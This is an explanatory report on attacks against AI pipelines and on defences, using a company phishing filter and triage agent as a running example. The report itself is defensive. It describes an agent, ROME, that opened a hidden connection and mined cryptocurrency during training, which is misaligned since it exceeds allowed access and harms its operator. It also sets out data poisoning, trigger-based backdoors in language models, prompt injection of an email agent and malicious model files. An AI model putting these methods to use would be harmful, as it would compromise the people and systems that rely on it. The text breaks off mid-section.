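# Security weaknesses in AI pipelines, and whether AI can defend against hackers

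## What an AI pipeline is and who can reach each stage

An AI pipeline is the sequence of collecting data, preparing it, training a model on it, and using that model to analyse new data. Engineers run most of these steps with automatic tools, a practice called machine-learning operations, or MLOps.

The first stage is data collection. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI pipelines, lists the common methods: copying web pages, connecting to other companies' software, reading sensors and gathering contributions from large numbers of people. Engineers then prepare the data by correcting errors, filling in missing values, removing duplicates and converting everything to one format. For most prediction tasks, somebody also has to label each example with the right answer, such as "phishing" or "harmless". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers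 that determine its output, to minimise its error on the labelled examples. After testing, the model goes into use and analyses new, unlabelled data. People correct some of its mistakes, and the corrections become part of the data for the next round of training.

Many companies take a model trained by someone else and train it further on their own data. This saves them a lot of money, but they also inherit any problems from the supplier's pipeline.

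### How this differs from ordinary software

In ordinary software, behaviour comes from code. A programmer who wants to block a sender writes a rule, colleagues can read it, and an attacker who wants to change it has to get at the code or the list of senders. In a trained model, the training algorithm derives the rules from examples. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American and allied agencies, says that whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic of the system. Anyone allowed to add training examples can therefore, in effect, edit the program. The same is true of anyone who can give feedback, and the NSA advises companies to handle user feedback to the same security standard as the original training data.

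*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces research on attacks against learning systems to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s, about a decade before the better-known experiments on image recognition. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. An attacker could also stop a chosen victim from receiving particular emails, again using only training messages.

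A conventional program keeps behaving as it did on the day of its release, but a trained model can fail silently as its inputs change over time (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *SecMLOps*). For example, a filter trained on last year's scams misses more of this year's when they look different, and it produces no error message. An attacker can exploit this by deliberately changing the inputs slowly.

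Defences are also less certain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms. Engineers adopt most protections because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

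An AI pipeline also has the usual problems of computer security, because it runs on ordinary machines and networks and uses passwords that people can steal. Defenders have to deal with both these weaknesses and the ones specific to AI, and an attacker can use either kind to reach and exploit the other.

### A running example: the phishing filter

A company might build its own filter against phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. It trains the filter on web pages gathered by a crawler (a program that visits and copies pages) and on emails that staff report by pressing a button. Analysts label both. Training starts from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The finished filter scores every incoming email, and an AI agent investigates the ones it flags.

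An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running tools and reading the results. This one reads the flagged message, looks up its links, searches other mailboxes for similar messages, and then closes the alert or passes it to an analyst. The analysts' corrections go into the next round of training.

The attack surface of this system is every point where an outsider can put something in or get something out, which is close to the definition in NIST's glossary entry *attack surface*. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a party the company does not trust to one it does. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as one example, and adds that data crossing such a line may need checking before the system relies on it. The table covers the pipeline's stages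 in order.

| Stage | Who can write to it | Who can read from it | What runs, and with which rights | What a success gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone with a website the crawler visits; anyone who emails the staff; staff who report emails | Data engineers; the storage provider | Crawler and mail connector, with internet access, read access to reported emails and write access to the data store | Chosen examples in the training data; a harmful file inside the company's network |
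| Preparation and labelling | Data engineers; analysts and contractors who label; makers of the software that opens the files | Everyone who prepares or labels | Scripts that open and convert files, with read and write access to the whole data store | Wrong labels; control of the machine that opens the files; copies of staff email |
| Training | Data scientists; the supplier of the base model; makers of the training software | Anyone with access to the model store | Training job, with read access to all the data, cloud passwords and the right to replace the model | A filter with hidden behaviour; the model itself; free computing power |
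| Analysis by the filter | Anyone who emails the staff | Analysts see the scores; senders can sometimes infer the verdict | Filter, with read access to all incoming email and the right to hold messages back | A phishing email in an inbox, or a genuine one held back |
| Analysis by the agent | Senders of flagged emails; owners of the pages the agent looks up | Analysts; any outside service the agent contacts | Agent, with access to mailboxes and search tools and the right to close alerts | A closed alert; leaked email; use of the agent's other tools |
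| Feedback | Staff who report emails; analysts who correct verdicts | Data engineers; analysts | Job that copies verdicts into the training data | Influence on every later version of the filter |

Anyone with an email account can get text into several stages of this pipeline. Their message passes through the filter and perhaps reaches the agent. If a staff member finds it suspicious enough to report, it also enters the training data. An attacker who wants to influence training may therefore send emails that are meant to be reported.

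Staff reports of phishing make poor labels even when no attacker is involved. Microsoft says 90 percent of reported phishing emails are harmless, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*. This is a vendor's figure, but if it is roughly right, a company that labeled 1,000 reported emails as phishing would mislabel about 900 of them. An analyst or, increasingly, an AI agent has to check each report before it is used as a label, and an attacker can try to influence that check too.

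Organised spam groups have tried to skew Google's spam classifier by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam", according to Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site. Google takes this feedback from the public. The company in the example takes feedback only from its staff, so fewer people can attack it this way, but the risk remains.

Agents of this kind are already on sale. Microsoft introduced its Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and later made it generally available. It classifies the emails that staff report, closes false alarms and passes malicious cases to people. The agent has its own identity on the network, which needs permission to open emails, analyse their content and manage alerts. Microsoft lists the same permissions for viewing the agent's results and for teaching it through feedback. An attacker who stole an analyst's account could therefore read the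 agent's verdicts and try to change later ones. Microsoft's broader Security Alert Triage Agent restricts feedback, using it only when analysts give it explicitly and the customer approves it.

### What attackers damage, and from what position

Security specialists classify damage by which of three properties it affects. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or made the system act against its purpose. An attacker who gets the filter to mark a phishing email as harmless violates its integrity. Confidentiality means that only authorised people learn what the system holds, which here includes the text of staff emails and the parameters of the trained filter. Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often call this "privacy".

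Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. An attacker might flood the agent with suspicious messages until genuine alerts wait for hours, or until the computing bill forces the company to turn the agent off. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists the second kind of attack, called "denial-of-wallet", under availability. Availability is also lost when a filter holds back so much genuine email that staff disable it, even though every machine is still running.

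Attackers differ in what they can reach. An outsider can send email, publish web pages and watch what happens. A data contributor provides examples or labels for training, and might be an employee who reports emails, a labelling contractor or the owner of a crawled website. A supplier provides the base model, the software libraries or the agent's tools. An insider has legitimate access to the data stores, the training machines or the settings. Natanzi and Tang use a finer scheme with seven attacker models. It separates, for example, someone who sends ordinary prompts from someone who sends many and adapts each to the last response.

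An attacker can move between these positions. Natanzi and Tang describe one who begins as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an AI system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's response to gain further access. A stolen password can give an attacker insider access more directly. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites research by IBM's X-Force team showing that an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models on three widely used platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI. Security planning therefore has to treat anyone who has obtained an insider's login as an insider.

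Attackers differ in what they know about a system as well as in which parts they can reach. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and value white-box attacks mainly as a test of the worst case. An attack on the phishing filter would probably be gray-box, because an outsider who finds out which open-weight model the company started from can download it and study its design without touching the company's network.

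### Flaws, exploits and zero-days

A flaw is a mistake in software that an attacker can use. Security writers call it a vulnerability, though NIST's glossary entry *vulnerability* also includes weak procedures and controls. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain something the attacker should not have. For example, the script that unpacks attachments from reported emails might mishandle very long file names. The mishandling is the flaw, and an attachment that uses it to run the attacker's program is an exploit.

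A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the product's maker has a fix for it. NIST defines a zero-day attack somewhat differently, as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. Only the first definition covers a flaw that is public but has no fix yet.

Some pipeline weaknesses do not fit this vocabulary. When an attacker poisons a model by planting or altering training data, every line of code may still be correct. A software update will not repair the model, so the company has to either find the bad examples and retrain, or go back to an older version.

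### Ranking the entry points

A company cannot guard every entry point equally, so it needs to rank them by risk. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a measure of how much an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. For a pipeline, a company can approximate this by identifying the least privileged person who can reach each entry point and the rights of the program that reads that person's input.

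By this test, the agent comes first in the phishing example, because any stranger can reach it and it has access to mailboxes and the power to close alerts. The main threat is prompt injection, in which a language model reads text hidden in other material and obeys it as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes a very similar case, in which malicious prompts in phishing emails cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with five partner agencies, including the American agency CISA (2026), which announced it in May. The agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They also describe the "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with few privileges manipulates into doing what they could not do directly. The action then looks legitimate in the logs,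 because the trusted program carried it out.

The base model and the software libraries would come next. Few attackers can tamper with them, but one who succeeds may control the training job, along with its passwords and every email in the data store. The scripts that open crawled pages and reported attachments belong at about the same level. Anyone can send them a file, and the damage depends on whether the scripts contain a flaw that the file can exploit.

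Labels and feedback rank lower in the short run because one wrong label has little effect. The effect can last, though, because the same data may be used to train every later version of the filter. Evasion, which means changing an email until the filter misjudges it, ranks last in this example. Every spammer can try it, but each success delivers only one message, and the recipient may still recognise it as spam. A company whose staff can approve large payments by email would reasonably rank evasion higher.

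The ranking is a judgement, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so heavily on the use. The ranking also depends on design. The company has to accept email from strangers, so it can do little about who reaches the agent, but it can reduce what the agent can do. Microsoft made a similar change for the analysts who investigate reported emails. According to Topedia's *New Defender XDR permission scopes access to user-reported malware and phishing emails*, they used to need read access to all the organisation's email, but a new permission covers only the emails associated with alerts. Microsoft planned to finish rolling it out in May 2026. An agent that could read only the flagged message, and could recommend closing an alert but not close it, would drop several places in the ranking.

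The company's agent defends against attackers, but it also reads email from strangers, who can use those messages to attack it. The company therefore needs to know how to secure each stage of the pipeline and how it would notice that a check had failed. It also needs to know whether AI can find flaws, repair them and stop break-ins as fast as skilled human hackers and AI attackers can exploit those flaws.

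## Collecting data that attackers may have planted

Natanzi and Tang define data poisoning to include false feedback as well as planted or altered training data. Collected material can do harm even if no model is trained on it, for example when a dataset runs code as someone loads it, or when a model reads a planted document while answering a question.

### How a planted example changes a model

For each training example, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to move its output a little closer to the label, even if the label is false. Suppose an attacker gets phishing emails containing an odd phrase, such as "parking ballot", into the phishing filter's training data with the label "harmless". Training on each one lowers the phishing scores of emails that share its layout, wording or odd phrase. Thousands of correctly labelled emails share the ordinary features, so training on them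 reverses the effect of those features. No other email contains the phrase, so nothing corrects what the filter has learned about it. With enough planted examples, an attacker may be able to get a phishing email into an inbox just by adding "parking ballot".

A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that researchers' text triggers include words, sentences and writing styles. A backdoored model can do well on every ordinary test. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), BadNets, an early study of image classifiers, showed that such models behave normally on clean inputs and reliably misclassify inputs that contain the trigger.

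Poisoning can also cause general degradation, in which the filter gets worse at everything. An attacker might cause this by reversing labels in bulk, and an ordinary accuracy test can detect it. A targeted error affects one chosen kind of input and needs no trigger. For example, the filter might hold back every invoice from one supplier while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

Some poisoning attacks target the confidentiality of training data. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how planted examples can make a model memorise more of its training data, so that someone else can more easily work out whether it included a particular record. A filter trained on staff email could leak information this way.

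### Lapsed websites and timed Wikipedia edits

Hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training dataset and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it in practice.

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise copyright problems. Each user of such a dataset has to download the pictures from those addresses. Some website owners stop paying for their domain names, and anyone can then buy the names and put new pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million pictures, that is about 40,000.

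To test whether so few pictures could matter, they swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, even without changing any captions, which an attacker could not do. They also bought some lapsed domain names, served only error messages from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

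Their other attack requires control of a page for only a few minutes. Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the snapshot process, it copied articles in a fixed order on published dates, so they could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. They estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles, and into up to 25.3% in some other languages, but expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures. They gave no price for this attack, though editing Wikipedia is free.

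Carlini and colleagues also compared older and newer copies of two image datasets for signs that someone had already used lapsed names to poison data, and found none. Their search covered only that method and ended in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, calls attacks on web-scale datasets increasingly practical. Simpler forms of poisoning do happen outside the laboratory. The spam groups that marked their own messages as "not spam" were trying to poison Google's classifier.

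### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker must plant as a percentage of the training data. If attackers did need a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount.

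The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

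The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training set is that total divided by the size of the set. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if every model had required the same share as the smallest one.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
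|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length, whereas one person could write 250.

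The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model. The company in the example builds its filter this way. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once there were 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger.

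The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, writing gibberish, which is easy to learn and does little harm. The researchers left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. The number also depends on the training settings. In one series of fine-tuning runs, reducing the size of each parameter adjustment raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. A company should therefore not treat 250 as a fixed threshold, since an attack might succeed with fewer documents or need more.

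Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white corner patch to 500 digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then classified other patched digits as 7 only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. In an experiment with a language model, the rate of a planted behaviour rose from 0% to 72% after they added 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones.

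The proposed explanation is that when every example of a task contains the trigger, the model has no basis for linking the wrong answer to the trigger rather than to the task. Clean examples of the same task provide that basis, because in them the trigger and the wrong answer are both absent. A company could therefore train a test model on a new batch of emails, find nothing wrong, and then create a working backdoor by adding the batch to its other data. It should test each batch mixed with the other data it will use for training.

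### Whether the poison survives filtering and later training

Developers filter web text before training on it, so much planted material never reaches the model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through if an attacker posted it as comments on other people's websites. They tested this on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived the step that extracts text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of all pages. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the finished dataset, which is a lot for a person but feasible for automatic posting software.

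Studies disagree about what happens to the poison after that. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. The test favoured correction because the examples taught the model to answer German questions in English, the opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose corrective examples as well.

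Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and then fine-tuned their models on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. The two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text of three models to make them run a command of the attacker's choice when a trigger appeared. They then trained each model on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. With an ordinary-looking trigger and 32 tries per prompt, the smallest model ran the attacker's command at least once on 13.1% of prompts, and the largest, with 4 billion parameters, did so on 92.7%.

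The two studies differ in what they planted, how they wrote the poisoned text and how they trained the models afterwards, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement. One possible explanation is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so the model has few chances to unlearn its response in later training. Hu and colleagues also show that the figure of 250 is far from a general rule. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents and used a rarer trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, a much weaker effect than Souly and colleagues got with a tenth as many documents.

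*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a similarly mixed record, which includes the *Sleeper Agents* study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). In that study, backdoors that made a model write insecure code stayed active through safety training.

Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned examples to train two models to send questions to an outside server run by the attacker. The models initially did this on at most 0.2% of inputs. The researchers then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. Because the server supplied correct answers, this training reinforced the behavior, which rose to 40% to 98% of inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% of others. With a lower proportion of poisoned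 examples, the behavior did not spread. The attack also requires training machines that can connect to the internet, so a company can block it by cutting off outgoing connections.

A company that starts from an open-weight model should therefore not count on its own training to remove what attackers may have planted in the model. It should test the model on arrival and again after the last round of training.

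### Reports and feedback as a way in

An attacker may send the company emails that are meant to be reported, in order to block genuine mail. The attacker could fill crude phishing emails with the words that a real supplier uses in its invoices. Staff would report them, and analysts would correctly label them as phishing. The filter may then learn to treat the supplier's vocabulary as a warning sign and hold back real invoices. Nelson and colleagues' attacks on the SpamBayes spam filter worked in a similar way.

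An attacker who wants to get phishing emails past a filter can first send irritating but harmless emails that all contain the same phrase. Staff report them, analysts correctly clear them, and the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of harmless mail. These reports would not stand out, since most of what staff report is harmless. In both cases every label is right, so checking the labels again would not reveal the attack.

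The SpamBayes attack needed 1% of the training messages. If the company retrained only on its latest 5,000 reports, an attacker would need 50 emails, which one person could send in an afternoon. If it retrained on an archive of 100,000, the attacker would need 1,000. A larger archive therefore helps against general degradation, but the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest it may not help against a backdoor. These results come from different kinds of model, and neither shows how many emails an attack on this filter would need. The company can measure this by adding marked, harmless examples to a test copy of the filter and counting how many it takes to change the verdicts.

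Chatbots have the same weakness. Their developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train the chatbots on the choices. Lai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned this kind of feedback so that a single trigger word made a model comply with harmful requests in general.

The company should hold new reports until someone has checked them, and group similar emails so that one campaign counts once. It should also separate permission to report from permission to set labels, so that someone who steals an ordinary employee's account cannot do both.

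### What to check before the data enters training

**Provenance** is a record of where data came from and what has been done to it since. For each example, the company should store the web address or sender, the date, the person who labelled it and every later change. If a source turns out to be bad, engineers can then find all its examples and every version of the filter trained on them. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can comment without logging in, and treating comments separately from the main text. Provenance doesn't show whether a source is honest, and it can go out of date. The lapsed websites kept their addresses after they were sold, so the company should also record when each site's registration last changed. Examples of unknown origin are a sign that the record has failed.

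**Stored hashes can reveal changed content.** A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With a secure method, any change to the file produces a different hash. The company stores the hash when it approves a page or picture and compares it with the hash of every later download. This stops the lapsed-website attack, but it also rejects harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million pictures five years after its first download. About 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Looser hashes that ignore resizing would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a different picture that still matches. For a modest collection of web pages, keeping the approved copies and training on those is simpler. Neither method helps if the content was already bad when the company approved it. A sudden rise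 in mismatches from one site is worth investigating, because the site may have a new owner.

**Delayed and randomised snapshots.** Crawling pages at unpredictable times makes it harder for an attacker to time an edit. Carlini and colleagues calculated that copying Wikipedia in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, given that editors took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. Waiting before accepting a change also gives editors time to undo it. They estimated that editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot. The company can also fetch a page again after the wait and check what changed. Delay does nothing against an attacker who owns the page, and it works poorly on pages that few people watch. It also means that a filter trained on week-old examples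 is a week behind the latest scams. If people keep finding bad edits in snapshots that the company has already accepted, the wait is too short.

**The company should cap the number of examples any one source can supply.** A percentage cap would grow with the dataset. At 1%, one source could supply 1,000 examples to a dataset of 100,000, and 90 were enough in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment. Attackers can get around a cap by using many accounts or websites, so the company should also group sources that share wording, registration details or sending servers, and watch for many new sources that each stay just under the limit. The cap is needed even if the company filters out bad examples, because a filter that catches 90% of 2,500 planted documents still leaves 250.

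One defence is a **trusted test set**, a collection of emails that trusted staff gathered and labelled, which never enters training and which only a few people can change. Before releasing a new version of the filter, the company runs it on this set and compares the results with those of the previous version. The test catches general degradation, and it catches targeted errors if the set includes the kind of email affected. It will usually miss a backdoor, because the set does not contain the trigger. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored about the same as the clean one on standard tests after their first stage of training, averaging 58.5% against 58.3%. The 2026 survey lists methods that look for backdoors using a small clean set and the model's parameters. The company could try these, since it has the parameters of its own filter.

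### Signs of a poisoned model

A fall in accuracy across all kinds of email suggests general degradation of the training data, although a change in the scammers' methods can have the same effect. Running the old and new versions of the filter on the same emails helps to tell them apart. If scams have changed, both versions will do badly on recent emails. If the new training data is bad, the new version will also do worse on older emails that the previous one classified correctly.

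Errors that cluster around one sender, supplier or topic suggest that an attacker planted data to cause them. To look for a backdoor, analysts can collect phishing emails that the old version caught but the new one lets through, and search them for a shared phrase or feature that could be the trigger. If deleting a meaningless phrase changes the verdict from harmless to phishing, they should trace every training example that contains it. A backdoor may show no sign until the attacker starts using the trigger, so this search only works after that.

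An agent's actions are often the best evidence. Lai and colleagues gave a sample of training transcripts to an AI auditor with general instructions. It flagged 22, only one of which contained a call to the attacker's server. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 out of 409 and found none of the calls. The researchers thought that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have noticed them.

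Network records can reveal behaviour that transcript checks miss. Lai and colleagues describe how ROME, an agent made by the Chinese company Alibaba, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. No attacker had planted this behaviour. Monitoring of the training run missed it, and the company found out from firewall alerts.

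## Loading, cleaning and labelling data safely

In the preparation stage, the company's scripts open the collected emails and web pages, clean them and label them. A planted file can mislead the filter through its content, and it can also take control of the machine that opens it. The programs that read attachments, archives and web pages are complex and often contain flaws, and they usually run on machines that can reach the whole data store.

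Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks on training systems by IBM's X-Force Red, a team that breaks into clients' networks at their request. In one attack, the team found the password to a model store typed into a notebook, a document data scientists often use to combine code with its results. Training machines also keep passwords in environment variables, which programs on the machine can read. According to Hawkins, these often include logins for other training systems and company data stores. An attacker who gets code running on one such machine may need no further flaw to reach the rest of the pipeline.

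Data preparation can go wrong in three ways. A file can make the program that loads it run code or read private files. A cleaning step can change what an example means, so the filter learns from something no analyst saw. A person, a script or a supplier can alter the labels.

### Files that attack the program that opens them

Some file formats are designed to hold instructions, such as spreadsheet macros. Others are meant to hold only data, but an attacker can exploit a flaw in the program that reads them, such as its mishandling of the long file name in the earlier example.

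The settings file that comes with many datasets can also be dangerous. It lists which files to load and how. If the loader accepts any location, an attacker can list a file on the company's own machine, such as one that holds passwords. The loader then copies the passwords into the dataset as if they were a training example, and anyone with access to the dataset can read them. Some loaders also run scripts that come with the data. OpenAI has published a technical report on the July 2026 break-in through a dataset on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets.

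The company should convert everything it collects to plain text or simple tables before any other program opens it. Its loader should reject scripts and any location outside the dataset's folder. Conversion loses layout, logos and attachments, which help to identify phishing. The company can keep the originals in a separate store, but then it has to protect that store and control who opens the files.

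### Why some model files can carry code

The filter starts from a downloaded open-weight model, which is also a file from strangers. Many models made with PyTorch, a widely used library for training, are saved in pickle, Python's format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function. That function might arrange numbers in a table or start another program. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files you do not trust.

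Safer formats store only the model's parameters. A safetensors file, for example, starts with a list of the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to call a function, so such a file could run code only through a flaw in the loader.

Besides its parameters, a working model needs code that defines its structure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that a company that accepts only parameters still has to trust that code and the other software the model needs.

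Some formats fall in between. Keras, another popular library, saves a description of the model's layers along with the parameters, and its loader builds the layers from that description. The loader's safe mode is supposed to block dangerous content, but in early 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a model file run an attacker's code during loading even in safe mode. A later flaw let a model file turn safe mode off.

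### What file scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools. Most of them read a file without running it and look for patterns known from earlier attacks, so they tend to miss new methods. After the 2025 Keras flaw became public, one company supplied Hugging Face with a rule to detect it, but weeks later other scanners on the site were still missing files that used the flaw.

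Digregorio and colleagues tried running the models and watching what they did to the computer. Harmless behaviour is easier to define for models than for ordinary programs, which vary widely. Loading one PyTorch model is much like loading another, because the same library carries out most of the steps. The researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded the requests to the operating system, and checked by hand which were legitimate. This gave them a list of permitted actions, at most 21 entries long, for each library and each phase, such as loading a model or using it to analyse data. Their tool, RE-MOAT, flags anything else, such as a network connection or an attempt to read login keys.

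RE-MOAT detected all 31 sample attacks, including some based on a flaw that was not yet public. The researchers then used it to load 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were malicious. The collection may contain more malicious files, because the researchers excluded another 10,815 files that needed missing software, checked by hand only the files that RE-MOAT flagged, and did not test what the models did after loading.

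They also compared RE-MOAT with other tools on 334 pickle-based models from an earlier study, counting 59 as harmful and 275 as harmless.

| Tool | How it works | Harmful models missed (of 59) | Harmless models rejected (of 275) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for known dangerous patterns | 5 | 35 |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few suspicious actions during loading | 17 | 1 |
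| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Allows only the functions needed to load parameters | 0 | 117 |
| Fickling | Allows only functions from a list of trusted libraries | 0 | 117 |
| PickleBall | Works out permitted steps from the source code of the library that made the model | 0 | 73 |
| RE-MOAT | Flags actions outside the permitted list | 0 | 0 |

RE-MOAT's perfect score depends on what counts as harmful. The earlier study had labelled another 21 models malicious, and RE-MOAT missed all of them. Digregorio and colleagues reclassified them as harmless because they do no damage when loaded, and 18 of them only evaluate a simple command such as printing a message. A company that wants no code in its model files would still want to reject all 21. ModelScan's result may also overstate how well it works, because the harmful models used well-known methods that scanner makers had had time to study.

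Weights-only loading rejected 42.5% of the harmless models, which would be a serious problem for a site that has to accept everyone's files. The company in the example needs only one base model and can choose one that loads this way. However, it has fewer models to choose from, and an engineer has to spend time reviewing the code that defines the model's structure.

Running a suspect model under RE-MOAT adds a few seconds, and the researchers estimate that an experienced analyst needs one or two working days to add support for another library. Malware can evade this kind of test by staying inactive when it detects monitoring. The researchers knew of no model files that did this and did not build in protection against it.

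### The fake privacy filter

Attackers can avoid model scanners by persuading people to run a script. On 7 May 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer found malware in a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to download the files and run a start-up script.

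The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers could change the command at any time without editing the files on Hugging Face, so a scan of those files would not have found the final program. That program also checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that analysts often use to study malware. Attackers could try the same check in a model file.

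The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had automatically generated names that fit one of two patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown.

Weights-only loading would not have helped, because the victims ran the script themselves. Engineers should follow the link to a model from its developer's website, check the publisher's name, and write their own loading code instead of running the scripts that come with the model. This takes longer, and it rules out some models that work only with their own scripts.

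### Two attacks through one software package

The preparation scripts also depend on packages, which are software that other people write and publish. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many AI services through one interface. A company might use it to produce draft labels with a language model. Attackers planted malware in LiteLLM twice in 2026.

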